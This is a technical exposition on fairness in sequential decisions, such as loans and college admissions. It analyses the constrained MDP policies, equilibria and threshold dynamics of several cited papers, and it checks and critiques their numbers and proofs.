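| State | Next state | Individual reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, start | Majority, later | 0 |
| Majority, later | Stays there | 1 |
| Minority, start | Minority, poor, after action 0; minority, good, after action 1 | 0 |
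| Minority, poor | Stays there | 0 |
| Minority, good | Stays there | 2 |

Only the action in the minority's starting state matters. The first round has half the total weight, so each group spends half its discounted time in its starting state and half in later states. The majority's long-run reward is

$$\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac12.$$

If the decision-maker takes action 1 with probability $q$, the minority's long-run reward is

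$$\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times2q=q.$$

A deterministic policy sets $q$ to 0 or 1, so the minority gets either 0 or 1 and the disparity is 1/2. Setting $q = 1/2$ gives the minority 1/2 and achieves exact parity. With a tolerance of 0.1, any $q$ from 0.4 to 0.6 is fair. If action 0 is more profitable, the decision-maker will choose $q = 0.4$.

The coin flip equalises the groups' average long-run rewards but not individuals' rewards. Each majority member gets 1/2, while about half of the minority get 1 and the rest get 0.

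With one fairness constraint, a bank would need to randomise in at most one state, however many states there are. A corner solution of a linear program has no more positive unknowns than binding constraints. Each state the policy visits has one flow constraint and needs at least one positive $\lambda(s,a)$. The fairness constraint allows one more positive $\lambda(s,a)$, which lets the policy mix two actions in one state. In the lending example, that state is a low score in group A. Each further binding constraint can add another such state.

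### When no policy is fair

Removing the reward of 2 from the minority's good state gives the MDP described earlier, in which the minority gets no reward under any policy. Parity is then impossible for any tolerance below 1/2, so a solver would report that the program has no solution.

The modeller can check in advance whether a fair policy exists by comparing the ranges of long-run reward that each group could receive. If the policy may use the group label, the bank can set each group's reward separately, and by randomising it can reach any value between the group's lowest and highest. A fair policy then exists exactly when the distance between the two ranges is no more than the tolerance. In the original example, the majority's range is the single point 1/2 and the minority's runs from 0 to 1, so they overlap. Without the minority's reward, the ranges are the points 1/2 and 0, so a fair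 policy exists only if the tolerance is at least 1/2.

Solving four ordinary MDPs gives the ends of the two ranges. If the ranges are too far apart, the modeller knows the smallest disparity any policy can achieve and which group's prospects prevent a smaller one.

The earlier guarantee for state-independent rewards, such as 1 per loan, is a special case. Both groups then have the same range, so a solution exists even at a tolerance of zero. That solution may not be good for applicants, since refusing everyone also satisfies parity.

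### Larger problems

The linear program has a variable for every state-action pair, so it suits problems with a manageable number of states. In the loan MDP, $a$ and $b$ can grow without limit. Wen and colleagues rounded and capped them to test their program. With a tolerance of 0.01, the fair policy earned 0.68 with a disparity of 0.01, while an unconstrained policy earned 0.69 with a disparity of 0.26.

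If a bank chooses a whole portfolio of loans at once, the state must describe every applicant, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of applicants. Twenty applicants with ten possible states each have $10^{20}$ joint states. The number of groups can also grow exponentially with the number of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 59,049 ways to define a group by fixing some attributes and ignoring the rest. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) gives an efficient method for handling many groups when the state space is small, provided that a separate routine can search the groups quickly. For large state spaces and arbitrary groups, its algorithm converges to the best policy, but its running time has no polynomial bound.

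For general MDPs, Wen and colleagues use the *constrained cross-entropy method*, a search by trial and selection. It starts with a formula that turns a state into an approval probability and has a few adjustable parameters. The bank then repeats four steps:

1. Draw many candidate settings of the parameters from a normal distribution.
2. Simulate applicants under each candidate, and estimate its profit and disparity.
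3. If enough candidates meet the tolerance, keep the most profitable of them. Otherwise, keep the candidates with the smallest disparities.
4. Shift the distribution towards the kept candidates, giving more weight to the more profitable ones.

Suppose the search keeps three candidates out of ten. If five meet the tolerance, it keeps the three most profitable of those. If only two do, it keeps both and adds the candidate with the next smallest disparity, regardless of its profit. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses a version for several constraints, which ranks candidates by how many constraints they violate and then by the total size of the violations.

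This method can handle continuous states and labels that change, because the simulation can record where each person started. It can also limit the search to policies that ignore group membership. But unlike the linear program, it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. It may return one that is only better than similar policies, or fail to find a fair policy when one exists.

The disparity is also only an estimate from a limited number of simulated applicants and rounds. Wen and colleagues therefore apply a stricter limit during the search, for example 0.08 when the real tolerance is 0.1. They prove that the returned policy is fair with high probability if they run enough simulations for long enough. The number of simulations required grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance requires four times as many.

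### The credit-score simulation

Wen and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on the loan MDP, using 50 rounds and a tolerance of 0.1. They fitted the starting beliefs to American FICO credit scores and compared the resulting policy with those of three other banks.

The race-blind bank maximises profit. It doesn't need to know applicants' race, because in this model the credit file contains everything relevant to repayment. Another bank imposes parity only on the starting population, as if decisions never changed anyone's file. The conservative bank must be fair however the population changes. With a reward of 1 per loan, this forces it to approve every applicant with the same probability, whatever their file.

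| Bank | Reward, demographic parity | Disparity | Reward, equality of opportunity | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Ignores dynamics | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Constrained cross-entropy | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a fairness constraint. A bank that applies the constraint but ignores the dynamics reduces the disparity from 0.42 to 0.14 under demographic parity, and it barely misses the tolerance under equality of opportunity. The case for modelling the dynamics is stronger when the tolerance is tight. With a demographic parity tolerance of 0.05, the bank that ignored the dynamics had a disparity of 0.079, and with a tolerance of 0.025 it had 0.052, about twice the limit. The cross-entropy method stayed within the limit each time, with almost the same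 reward.

The rewards are hard to interpret. Fifty repaid one-unit loans at 17.3% interest earn about 8.7 units, so 10.43 cannot be the bank's plain profit. Under the published parameters, an average applicant repays with probability 0.68, well below the bank's break-even point of about 0.85. Wen and colleagues say they chose the interest rate to make the average applicant profitable, which doesn't match these numbers. A conservative bank with those parameters would do best to lend to nobody and earn zero.

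One possible explanation is that every reward includes a constant of 10, perhaps because the cross-entropy method uses rewards as weights, which must be positive. If so, demographic parity reduced the bank's profit of 0.43 by 0.03, or about 7%, rather than the 0.3% calculated from the raw figures. The conservative bank would have achieved perfect parity by refusing everyone.

Because Wen and colleagues set the dynamics by hand, the 0.14 is no estimate of what would happen at a real bank.

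### How the planning horizon changes admissions

In the lending example, the bank had to accept a lower profit to treat group A fairly. But a decision-maker that benefits enough from a group's progress may help it even without a fairness constraint. *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) studies a college that only wants to maximise the number of successful students.

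The state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1 that describes how much societal bias holds back a disadvantaged group. Both groups have the same spread of ability, from 0 to 1. An advantaged student's chance of success equals their ability, while a disadvantaged student's chance is $s$ times their ability, so at $s=1$ the bias has no effect. In the main experiments, 30% of applicants are disadvantaged and the college admits 15% of all applicants. It chooses a cutoff for the disadvantaged group, and the remaining places determine the cutoff for the advantaged group.

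Segal and colleagues compare two known ways in which admissions might change the bias. Under *representation dynamics*, disadvantaged students act as role models, and the next state is

$$0.7+0.3\times\frac{\text{disadvantaged group's admission rate}}{0.15}.$$

Under *relative success dynamics*, students who struggle reinforce a stereotype, and the next state is

$$0.7+0.3\times\frac{\text{average success chance of admitted disadvantaged students}}{\text{average success chance of admitted advantaged students}}.$$

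Neither can exceed 1. Applying these formulas at $s=0.8$ gives the following results for three possible decisions.

| Decision at $s=0.8$ | Applicants admitted who succeed | Next $s$, representation | Next $s$, relative success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit no disadvantaged students | 13.39% | 0.70 | 0.969 |
| Same cutoff for both groups | 13.40% | 0.72 | 0.966 |
| Same admission rate for both groups | 13.04% | 1.00 | 0.940 |

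A college that looks only one round ahead uses the same cutoff for everyone. Under representation dynamics, this leaves the disadvantaged group with almost no places, and soon with none. Equal admission rates lower the share of applicants who are admitted and succeed by about 0.35 percentage points in the first round, but remove the bias at once. From then on, that share is 13.88% each round, compared with 13.39% with a common cutoff. Equal admission rates are therefore better for the college than a common cutoff if its discount factor is above about 0.42.

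Under relative success dynamics, the same lower cutoff slows the group's progress. The bias falls fastest when the college admits no disadvantaged students, which seems to be a flaw in the formula. With none admitted, the group has no average success rate to compare, but the formula substitutes the success chance of its strongest applicant.

Segal and colleagues computed the college's best policy for a range of discount factors. With a factor of 0.2, the college admitted no disadvantaged students when the bias was severe, whether under representation dynamics, relative success dynamics or a mixture of the two. Once the bias was mild enough, the college acted to reduce it by setting a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group under representation dynamics and the mixture, but a higher one under relative success dynamics.

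They then measured fairness by the values of $s$ that followed the college's decisions. Over a single step, policies with higher discount factors were fairer but produced fewer successful students. Over 150 steps, these policies were fairer and also produced more successful students. Segal and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is between short-term and long-term results, not between fairness and success.

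The 150-step comparison may overstate this because Segal and colleagues evaluated each policy with the discount factor they had used to compute it. A higher factor gives more weight to later rounds, so if the bias falls over time, even an unchanged policy would look better. Evaluating every policy with one discount factor would avoid the problem.

Segal and colleagues' fairness measure also does not account for who is admitted, so a college could score well while excluding the disadvantaged group for several rounds, as long as the bias fell. They acknowledge that a higher cutoff for that group might be unfair regardless of its later effects.

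## Where a population settles under a fixed threshold

The college that Segal and colleagues studied reset its cutoffs whenever the level of bias changed, but many institutions keep one cutoff for years. Under a fixed threshold, a group's qualification rate often converges to an equilibrium. Two groups can converge to different rates, however, which leaves a permanent gap between them.

### The qualification-rate recursion

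Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, divide each group into people who are qualified, for instance because they would repay a loan, and people who are not. A person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and on whether the institution accepts them. Each group therefore has four probabilities, such as these:

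| | If rejected | If accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified now | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qualified now | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The institution sees only a score, so any threshold lets in some unqualified people and shuts out some qualified ones. Suppose it accepts 20% of the unqualified and 80% of the qualified. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the chances that an unqualified and a qualified person are qualified next round. Then

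$$g_0=0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.4=0.16,\qquad g_1=0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.9=0.84.$$

If $\alpha_t$ is the group's qualification rate in round $t$, the next rate is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=g_0(1-\alpha_t)+g_1\alpha_t.$$

The first term counts people who become qualified, and the second counts those who remain so.

In general $g_0$ and $g_1$ change whenever the threshold does. With a fixed threshold they are constants, provided that the four probabilities stay the same and that qualified and unqualified people each keep the same spread of scores. The next rate is then a linear function of the present one. Setting $\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t$ gives a single equilibrium,

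$$\alpha^*=\frac{g_0}{1-g_1+g_0}=\frac{0.16}{0.32}=0.5,$$

and subtracting it from both sides of the recursion gives

$$\alpha_{t+1}-\alpha^*=(g_1-g_0)(\alpha_t-\alpha^*).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.68. If two groups have the same $g_0$ and $g_1$, the gap between them shrinks by the same factor.

| Round | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
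| 1 | 0.364 | 0.636 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.592 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.471 | 0.529 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.008 |

At equilibrium, as many people become qualified each round as stop being qualified. At a qualification rate of 0.5, each of these groups is 8% of the population, so the rate stays constant even though individuals keep changing status.

The institution in this example never satisfies demographic parity before the population reaches equilibrium. It initially accepts 38% of group A and 62% of group B, and these rates converge only because the two groups become more alike.

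Convergence can be slow. With a factor of 0.68, a gap of 40 percentage points takes ten rounds to fall below one point. If people change less easily, say with $g_0=0.025$ and $g_1=0.975$, the equilibrium is still 0.5 but the factor is 0.95, and the same reduction takes 72 rounds, or 72 years if each round is a school year.

Real gaps sometimes close over such periods. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, give the example of Americans aged 25 or older with a bachelor's degree. In 1967, 13% of men and 8% of women had one, and in 2015 the figures were 32% and 33%. This is poor evidence for the fixed-threshold argument, though, because the rules changed in between. Title IX, a 1972 law, banned sex discrimination in education, and colleges dropped quotas that had kept women out.

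### When the gap persists

Now suppose acceptance does less for a second group. After acceptance, its unqualified members have a 0.2 chance of being qualified next round instead of 0.4, and its qualified members 0.8 instead of 0.9. Perhaps they get the same degree but fewer job offers. The threshold and the scores are as before, so

$$g_0=0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.2=0.12,\qquad g_1=0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.8=0.76,$$

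and the group settles at $0.12/0.36$, or one third. The first group still settles at 0.5, so the gap ends at about 17 points whatever the starting rates. If the second group starts at 0.7 and the first at 0.3, the first overtakes it in the third round.

This institution satisfies equality of opportunity in every round because it always accepts 80% of qualified people in both groups. The gap comes from what happens to people after the decision.

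Unequal scores can have the same effect even if the four probabilities match. Suppose a test underrates qualified members of one group, so the threshold accepts only 60% of them. With the original probabilities, $g_1$ falls to 0.78 and the group settles at about 0.42, partly because everyone faces the same cutoff.

Groups with different dynamics can still reach the same equilibrium, because the equilibrium depends only on the ratio of $g_0$ to $1-g_1$. A group with $g_0=0.08$ and $g_1=0.92$ also settles at 0.5, but more slowly. With one threshold, this equality would be a coincidence, though an institution may be able to produce it deliberately by setting a separate threshold for each group.

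### What has to stay fixed

The linear argument needs a fixed cutoff in the score, but a bank may believe its threshold is fixed when only its probability cutoff is. Suppose a score is twice as common among qualified people as among unqualified ones. If 30% of the group is qualified, someone with that score is qualified with probability $0.6/(0.6+0.7)$, or about 0.46. If half the group is qualified, the probability is about 0.67. A bank that lends to anyone with at least a 0.5 chance of being qualified refuses this applicant in the first case and approves them in the second. Its score cutoff therefore changes with the share of qualified people, so $g_0$ and $g_1$ are not constant.

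The recursion also assumes that people's scores reflect a change in their qualification immediately. In Zhang and colleagues' model, someone who became qualified last month draws a score from the same distribution as someone who has been qualified for twenty years. Real credit files take time to reflect such a change, so a bank would probably accept fewer than 80% of the newly qualified. A group with many newly qualified people would then have a lower $g_1$ than an established group with the same qualification rate, and the recursion would overstate how fast the newer group catches up.

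Mouzannar and colleagues also drop the assumption that each person responds only to the decision about them. In their model, people respond to how often the institution selects members of their group. Without a fairness constraint, the institution selects every qualified person and nobody else. This policy is fixed, but it makes the group's selection rate equal its qualification rate, so $g_0$ and $g_1$ change with that rate and the map can be nonlinear.

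A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each person looks at two random members of their own group, counts the selected ones as qualified, and ends up with whatever status is in the majority among the three of them. If the qualification rate is $\alpha$, an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability $\alpha^2$, a qualified person stays qualified with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^2$, and the next rate is

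$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)+\big[1-(1-\alpha)^2\big]\alpha=3\alpha^2-2\alpha^3.$$

Two groups have identical dynamics and face the same unchanging policy. The group that starts at 0.3 falls to 0.216, then 0.120, and eventually to zero. The group that starts at 0.7 rises to 0.784, then 0.880, and eventually to one.

Mouzannar and colleagues call a policy *equalising* if the gap vanishes from every pair of starting rates. This happens whenever the map from one round's rate to the next is a *contraction*, meaning that for some constant $L$ below 1, any two rates are at most $L$ times as far apart one round later. The linear example satisfies this with $L=0.68$. The majority example does not, because small gaps near a rate of one half grow by about 50% a round.

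A policy that equalises qualification rates may reduce the difference between groups less than it appears to. Mouzannar and colleagues note that these rates can change through self-selection. If unqualified people in one group stop applying, the rate among applicants rises even though nobody has become more able to repay. Their results about social equality assume that people's own qualifications change.

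### People who can't cross the threshold

The linear recursion converges to the same rate from any starting point except in two extreme cases. A University of Edinburgh tutorial illustrates the first with a frog that hops between two lily pads. The frog's two chances of hopping determine the share of time it spends on each pad, but if both are zero, it stays wherever it started. Likewise, if $g_0=0$ and $g_1=1$, nobody's qualification ever changes, and groups that start at 0.3 and 0.7 stay there. If $g_0=1$ and $g_1=0$, everyone's qualification changes each round, so these two groups swap rates every round.

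The same problem arises more easily with many score levels. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike and colleagues use a standard theorem about Markov chains, which are what MDPs become once the policy is fixed. If the policy, the repayment probabilities and the effects of decisions stay the same over time, a group's score distribution converges to the same limit from any start when the chain is *irreducible* and *aperiodic*. Irreducible means that people can get from every score to every other, perhaps over several rounds. Aperiodic means that the possible numbers of rounds to return to a score have no common divisor greater than one. The paper applies the theorem to each group separately, so each group is guaranteed to converge, but the two limits are guaranteed to be equal only if both groups have the same repayment probabilities at each score, the same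 score changes and the same policy.

A fixed cutoff can violate the first condition. Suppose the cutoff is 650 and, as Liu and colleagues assumed, a refusal doesn't change the score. If everyone in group A is at 500 and everyone in group B is at 600, nobody gets a loan, so no scores change. The groups have the same dynamics, but both start at equilibrium and stay 100 points apart.

If a refusal instead lowers a person's score by 50 points, as in the simulations of Valdrighi and colleagues, and refused people have no other way to raise their scores, everyone below the cutoff drops to the lowest possible score. Even good borrowers sometimes default, so after enough rounds everyone falls below the cutoff, and the groups end up equal, with everyone at the lowest score.

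In the example from Creager and colleagues, two groups facing the same cutoff move apart for a similar reason, since nobody ever crosses it. In the qualification-rate example, the groups converge because some rejected people become qualified anyway and some accepted people don't stay qualified. Whether a fixed threshold closes a gap in practice therefore depends heavily on what rejected people can do without the institution's help, such as borrowing elsewhere or retaking a test.

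### The Williams and Kolter lending model

Dividing people into qualified and unqualified leaves out how close each person is to the dividing line. Williams and Kolter, in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, instead give each person a repayment probability $x$ between 0 and 1 and use a Beta distribution to describe how $x$ varies across a group. These are real differences between people that the bank can see, whereas the Beta distribution in the loan MDP of Wen and colleagues represented a bank's uncertainty about one applicant.

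The distribution has a mean $\mu$ and a shape parameter $c$. In the earlier notation, $a=c\mu$ and $b=c(1-\mu)$. Repayment probabilities in the group are all close to the mean when $c$ is large and vary widely when it is small. With $c=2$ and $\mu=0.5$, every repayment probability from 0 to 1 is equally common.

The bank lends to everyone whose repayment probability is at least $A$. Let $p_+$ be the share of the group that gets a loan and $\mu_+$ the average repayment probability among those borrowers. The group's next mean is

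$$\mu_{t+1}=\beta\,p_+\,\mu_++\nu\,(1-p_+),$$

while $c$ stays the same. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, scales down the benefit of lending. Williams and Kolter set it below 1 because they take a default to hurt borrowers more than a repayment helps them. The number $\nu$ is the level towards which refusals pull the group.

Take $\beta=0.8$, $\nu=0.4$, $c=2$ and a threshold of 0.5. (These values are hypothetical, chosen so that the sums come out evenly.) If the group's mean is 0.5, half its members get loans and their average repayment probability is 0.75. The next mean is

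$$0.8\times0.5\times0.75+0.4\times0.5=0.5,$$

so the group is already at equilibrium. A group that starts at 0.25 moves to about 0.43 in one round, and a group that starts at 0.75 moves to about 0.63. The gap between them falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

For most thresholds there is no formula for the equilibrium, but it is easy to compute numerically. At least one equilibrium exists for any threshold above zero. A group with a mean of 0 moves up to $\nu$ and a group with a mean of 1 moves down to $\beta$, so some mean in between does not change.

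Williams and Kolter state as a theorem that every fixed threshold has exactly one equilibrium and that the group converges to it from any starting point. Their evidence for uniqueness is a numerical check over a grid of values of $A$, $c$, $\beta$ and $\nu$, which found a single equilibrium each time. This doesn't prove uniqueness, but it is reasonable support for a model with four parameters.

The stability claim also needs a qualification, because a group whose members are almost identical can cycle forever instead of settling. Suppose $\beta=0.8$, $\nu=0.4$ and the threshold is 0.36. When everyone's repayment probability is 0.4, the bank lends to all of them and the mean drops to 0.32. The bank then refuses all of them and the mean returns to 0.4. A search for equilibria would not detect this cycle. It can't occur if the threshold is at least $\nu/\beta$, because a higher mean today then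 always leads to a higher mean tomorrow, and the group moves steadily towards its equilibrium. Williams and Kolter's illustrations use a $c$ of 1.6 or 2, which makes members very different from one another, so the cycle is a problem for the general theorem more than for their examples.

### The threshold with the highest equilibrium

The value $\nu/\beta$ is also the threshold with the highest equilibrium mean. A person with repayment probability $x$ contributes $\beta x$ to the next mean if the bank lends to them and $\nu$ if it doesn't, so the next mean is highest when the bank lends to exactly those with $\beta x\ge\nu$.

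The threshold $\nu/\beta$ gives the highest next mean whatever the current mean is, so it also gives the highest equilibrium mean. Suppose another threshold has an equilibrium mean of $m$. Starting from $m$, the threshold $\nu/\beta$ leads to a next mean of at least $m$, so its own equilibrium mean can't be lower.

With $\beta=0.8$ and $\nu=0.4$, the best threshold is 0.5. The table shows where a population settles under other thresholds when $c=2$, and the consequences for a group A that starts at 0.41 and a group B that starts at 0.47.

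| Threshold | Equilibrium mean | Group A, from 0.41 | Group B, from 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lend to everyone) | 0 | loses | loses |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | loses | loses |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | gains | loses |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | gains | gains |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | gains | loses |
| 1 (lend to nobody) | 0.40 | loses | loses |

Williams and Kolter call an equilibrium *positive* if neither group ends below its starting mean, *negative* if neither ends above it, and *mixed* if it lies between the two starting means. Their curve of equilibria resembles the outcome curve of Liu and colleagues, but it shows the final state instead of the change after one round. The qualification-rate example has no interior peak. Acceptance helps everyone there, so the institution would get the highest rate, 0.8, by accepting everybody.

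In every row of the table the groups end up equal. Equality therefore says nothing about whether the threshold was a good one.

Williams and Kolter write that the best threshold must benefit both groups, but this is true only if both start below its equilibrium. In the example, groups that start at 0.6 and 0.7 both fall to 0.5, and they would fall further under any other threshold. So a negative equilibrium doesn't always mean that the bank chose badly. It means that a group ends up below where it started, which can happen even under the best policy for that group that the model allows.

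The same ceiling applies to policies that change over time, since no threshold can produce a higher next mean than the threshold $\nu/\beta$ does. One published example exceeds this ceiling. With $c=1.6$, $\nu=0.2$ and $\beta=0.99$, Williams and Kolter report that a lender who plans ahead brings groups with a high starting mean to 0.976. Under their update, the best threshold leads to a mean of about 0.71, and no policy can keep a group above that.

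A bank that cares only about this round's profit also uses a fixed threshold here. At interest rate $R$, it lends to anyone whose repayment probability is at least its break-even point, $1/(1+R)$. At 25% interest the threshold is 0.8, and both groups in the table settle at 0.45 instead of 0.50. The profitable threshold is stricter than the best one for borrowers whenever $R$ is below $\beta/\nu-1$. That limit is 100% interest in the example and nearly 400% with Williams and Kolter's own values, so a short-sighted lender would almost always lend less than is best for borrowers. Lenders who plan ahead or must satisfy a fairness metric may change their threshold as the mean changes, and then the fixed-threshold result no longer applies.

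Williams and Kolter also simulated the model using American credit scores, fitting one Beta distribution to black borrowers' scores and another to white borrowers' scores. When the lender had to use the same threshold for both groups, the groups reached the same mean, but both ended up worse off than when they started.

### Which assumptions make the groups equal

In the lending model, the groups settle at the same value because Williams and Kolter give them the same $\beta$, $\nu$, $c$ and threshold. The easiest of these to overlook is the shape number $c$, which controls how much a group's members vary. With $\beta=0.8$, $\nu=0.4$ and a threshold of 0.5, a group with $c=2$ settles at 0.5. A group whose members are nearly identical settles at about 0.4, because almost none of them differ enough from the rest to get a loan. This gap of about 0.1 remains even though both groups respond to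 loans and refusals in the same way. In their credit-score simulation, Williams and Kolter replaced the two fitted values of $c$ with their average, which removed this source of inequality by assumption.

The next table separates what each model needs for convergence from what it needs for equality.

| Model | Each group settles if | The groups settle at the same point if, in addition |
|---|---|---|
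| Qualification rate | The score cutoff, score distributions and four probabilities stay fixed, and $g_1-g_0$ is strictly between −1 and 1 | Both groups have the same ratio of $g_0$ to $1-g_1$, as they do when their probabilities and score distributions match |
| Many score levels | The policy and dynamics stay fixed, every score is reachable from every other, and there is no fixed cycle | Repayment probabilities, score changes and policy are the same for both groups |
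| Response to group selection rates | The map is a contraction | Nothing more, since both groups already share one map |
| Williams and Kolter | The threshold, $\beta$, $\nu$ and $c$ stay fixed, and members aren't nearly identical when the threshold is below $\nu/\beta$ | Both groups have the same threshold, $\beta$, $\nu$ and $c$ |

The conditions in the middle column are mostly about stability over time, and an institution can meet some of them by not changing its rule. Those in the last column require two social groups to be alike in every way that matters except their starting point. Zhang and colleagues think this is rarely true, since groups often differ in their resources for recovering from a rejection. The lender must also measure repayment equally well in both groups.

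All these results describe averages, so they are exact only for very large groups. In the first example, suppose each group has 100 members whose qualifications change independently. After both groups settle at 0.5, chance alone still gives the gap between them a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 members each, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points. A firm that compares two groups of a few dozen employees should expect visible gaps to appear and disappear even if everything in the table's last column is correct.

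Pokharel and colleagues, in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, found larger effects when places are scarce. They simulated a college with a fixed number of places, so its cutoff in effect moves with the competition. With places for 10% of the population and ten people in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations averaged close to 20 points. This was about the maximum possible, because nearly all the successful people came from one group. With 100 people in each group, the largest gap was about 10 points. These gaps faded, but they faded more slowly when college led to success more reliably, because a group that held most of the places then tended to keep them.

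In their model, a network advantage can make a gap between groups last. The advantage goes to whichever group is ahead and raises the chance of success for its members who didn't get into college. With college places for 30% of the population and a 90% success rate for graduates, an advantage of 15 percentage points is enough to leave the trailing group with no successful members in the long run.

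## What happens when the threshold is re-optimised each round

A college with a fixed number of places has to move its cutoff when the competition changes, and a profit-seeking bank has reason to move its cutoff when its applicants' qualification rate changes. If the bank resets its cutoff each round to maximise that round's gain, two groups with identical dynamics can end up with permanently different qualification rates, and a single group's rate can oscillate indefinitely.

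### The best cutoff when qualification is hidden

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the institution sees only a person's score $x$. Let $G_1(x)$ and $G_0(x)$ be the fixed densities of scores among a group's qualified and unqualified members. If a share $\alpha$ of the group is qualified, someone with score $x$ is qualified with probability

$$\gamma(x)=\frac{\alpha G_1(x)}{\alpha G_1(x)+(1-\alpha)G_0(x)}.$$

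The institution earns $u_+$ from accepting a qualified person and loses $u_-$ from accepting an unqualified one. It breaks even on anyone who is qualified with probability $c=u_-/(u_++u_-)$. Without a fairness constraint, its best policy is to accept everyone for whom $\gamma(x)$ is at least $c$. When $\alpha$ rises, $\gamma(x)$ rises at every score, so the cutoff score falls.

A fairness constraint ties the two cutoffs together. Under demographic parity, raising the common approval rate by one point brings in the next-best applicants from both groups, in proportion to the groups' sizes $p_A$ and $p_B$. The bank stops when this batch as a whole only breaks even, so the cutoffs $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ satisfy

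$$p_A\gamma_A(\theta_A)+p_B\gamma_B(\theta_B)=c.$$

Under equality of opportunity, the batch must contain the same fraction of each group's qualified members. The condition becomes

$$\frac{p_A\alpha_A+p_B\alpha_B}{p_A\alpha_A/\gamma_A(\theta_A)+p_B\alpha_B/\gamma_B(\theta_B)}=c,$$

which again says that a share $c$ of the batch is qualified.

As a hypothetical example, let scores run from 0 to 1, with $G_1(x)=2x$ and $G_0(x)=2(1-x)$ in both groups, so that qualified people tend to score higher than unqualified people. Suppose the bank breaks even at $c=0.5$, the groups are equally large, and 20% of A and 80% of B are qualified.

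| Policy | A's cutoff | B's cutoff | A approved | B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10% | 90% |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 35% | 65% |
| Demographic parity | 0.36 | 0.64 | 50% | 50% |

The test works the same way in both groups, but the unconstrained bank requires a much higher score from group A because someone who scores 0.5 is qualified with probability 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B.

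### How identical groups can split

In the earlier recursion for the qualification rate $\alpha$, the chance $g_0$ that an unqualified person is qualified next round and the chance $g_1$ that a qualified person still is were both constants. Now they depend on the cutoff, which depends on $\alpha$, so the next rate is no longer a linear function of $\alpha$.

Suppose both groups have these transition probabilities:

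| | If rejected | If accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified now | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Qualified now | 0.42 | 0.92 |

With the scores above, the unconstrained bank's cutoff is $1-\alpha$. It accepts a share $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of qualified people and $\alpha^2$ of unqualified people, and the next rate is

$$0.08+0.34\alpha+1.5\alpha^2-\alpha^3.$$

This map has equilibria at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The one at 0.5 is unstable because small deviations from it grow by about 9% a round. Under a fixed cutoff of 0.5, every group settles at 0.5.

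| Groups start at 0.4 and 0.6 | After one round | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 0.5 | 0.441 and 0.559 | Both 0.5 |
| Cutoff re-optimised each round | 0.392 and 0.608 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

The bank favours one group over the other only when profit justifies it. It lends less to the group with fewer qualified members, so fewer of them become qualified, and the next year's evidence justifies lending them even less.

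Either fairness constraint would bring the groups back together, but where they meet depends on their relative sizes. Suppose A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.8. If B makes up 70% of the population, A rises towards 0.8 and B stays near it. If A makes up 70%, both end at 0.2. The reason is easiest to see under equality of opportunity, where both groups face the same cutoff and the population therefore behaves like a single group. Its starting rate is 0.62 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, and these lie on opposite sides of the unstable equilibrium.

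### A unique equilibrium may not be stable

Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if every transition probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the cutoffs change continuously with the qualification rates. For a single group, the argument is the same as the earlier one for the lending model. The qualification rate rises when it is 0 and falls when it is 1, so it stays the same at some value in between.

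Whether there is only one equilibrium depends on what acceptance does to people. At equilibrium,

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}=\frac{1-g_1}{g_0}.$$

The left side always falls as $\alpha$ rises. Suppose acceptance lowers everyone's chance of being qualified next round, perhaps because accepted people stop trying, which Zhang and colleagues call the "lack of motivation" effect. A higher $\alpha$ then lowers the cutoff, so more people are accepted and the right side rises. For a bank without a fairness constraint, the two sides can therefore be equal at only one value of $\alpha$.

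If acceptance instead raises everyone's chance, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, both sides fall and can meet several times, as in the example with three equilibria. To rule this out, they require the right side to change by less than one unit per unit of $\alpha$, since the left side falls faster than that. Under a fairness constraint, each group's cutoff also depends on the other group's rate, so they put the same limit on that influence in both the leg-up and lack-of-motivation cases. These limits hold when acceptance and rejection have nearly the same effect, so the theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium when the institution has little influence over who becomes qualified.

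The proof seems to have a gap for demographic parity. It relies on a group's cutoff never rising when its qualification rate rises. But parity ties a small minority's approval rate to the majority's, so the bank has to raise the minority's cutoff as more of the minority qualify. With the score distributions above and 80% of the majority qualified, a very small minority's cutoff rises from about 0.07 to 0.10 as its qualification rate goes from 20% to 50%. The theorem's conclusion may still be right, but proving it would take a different argument.

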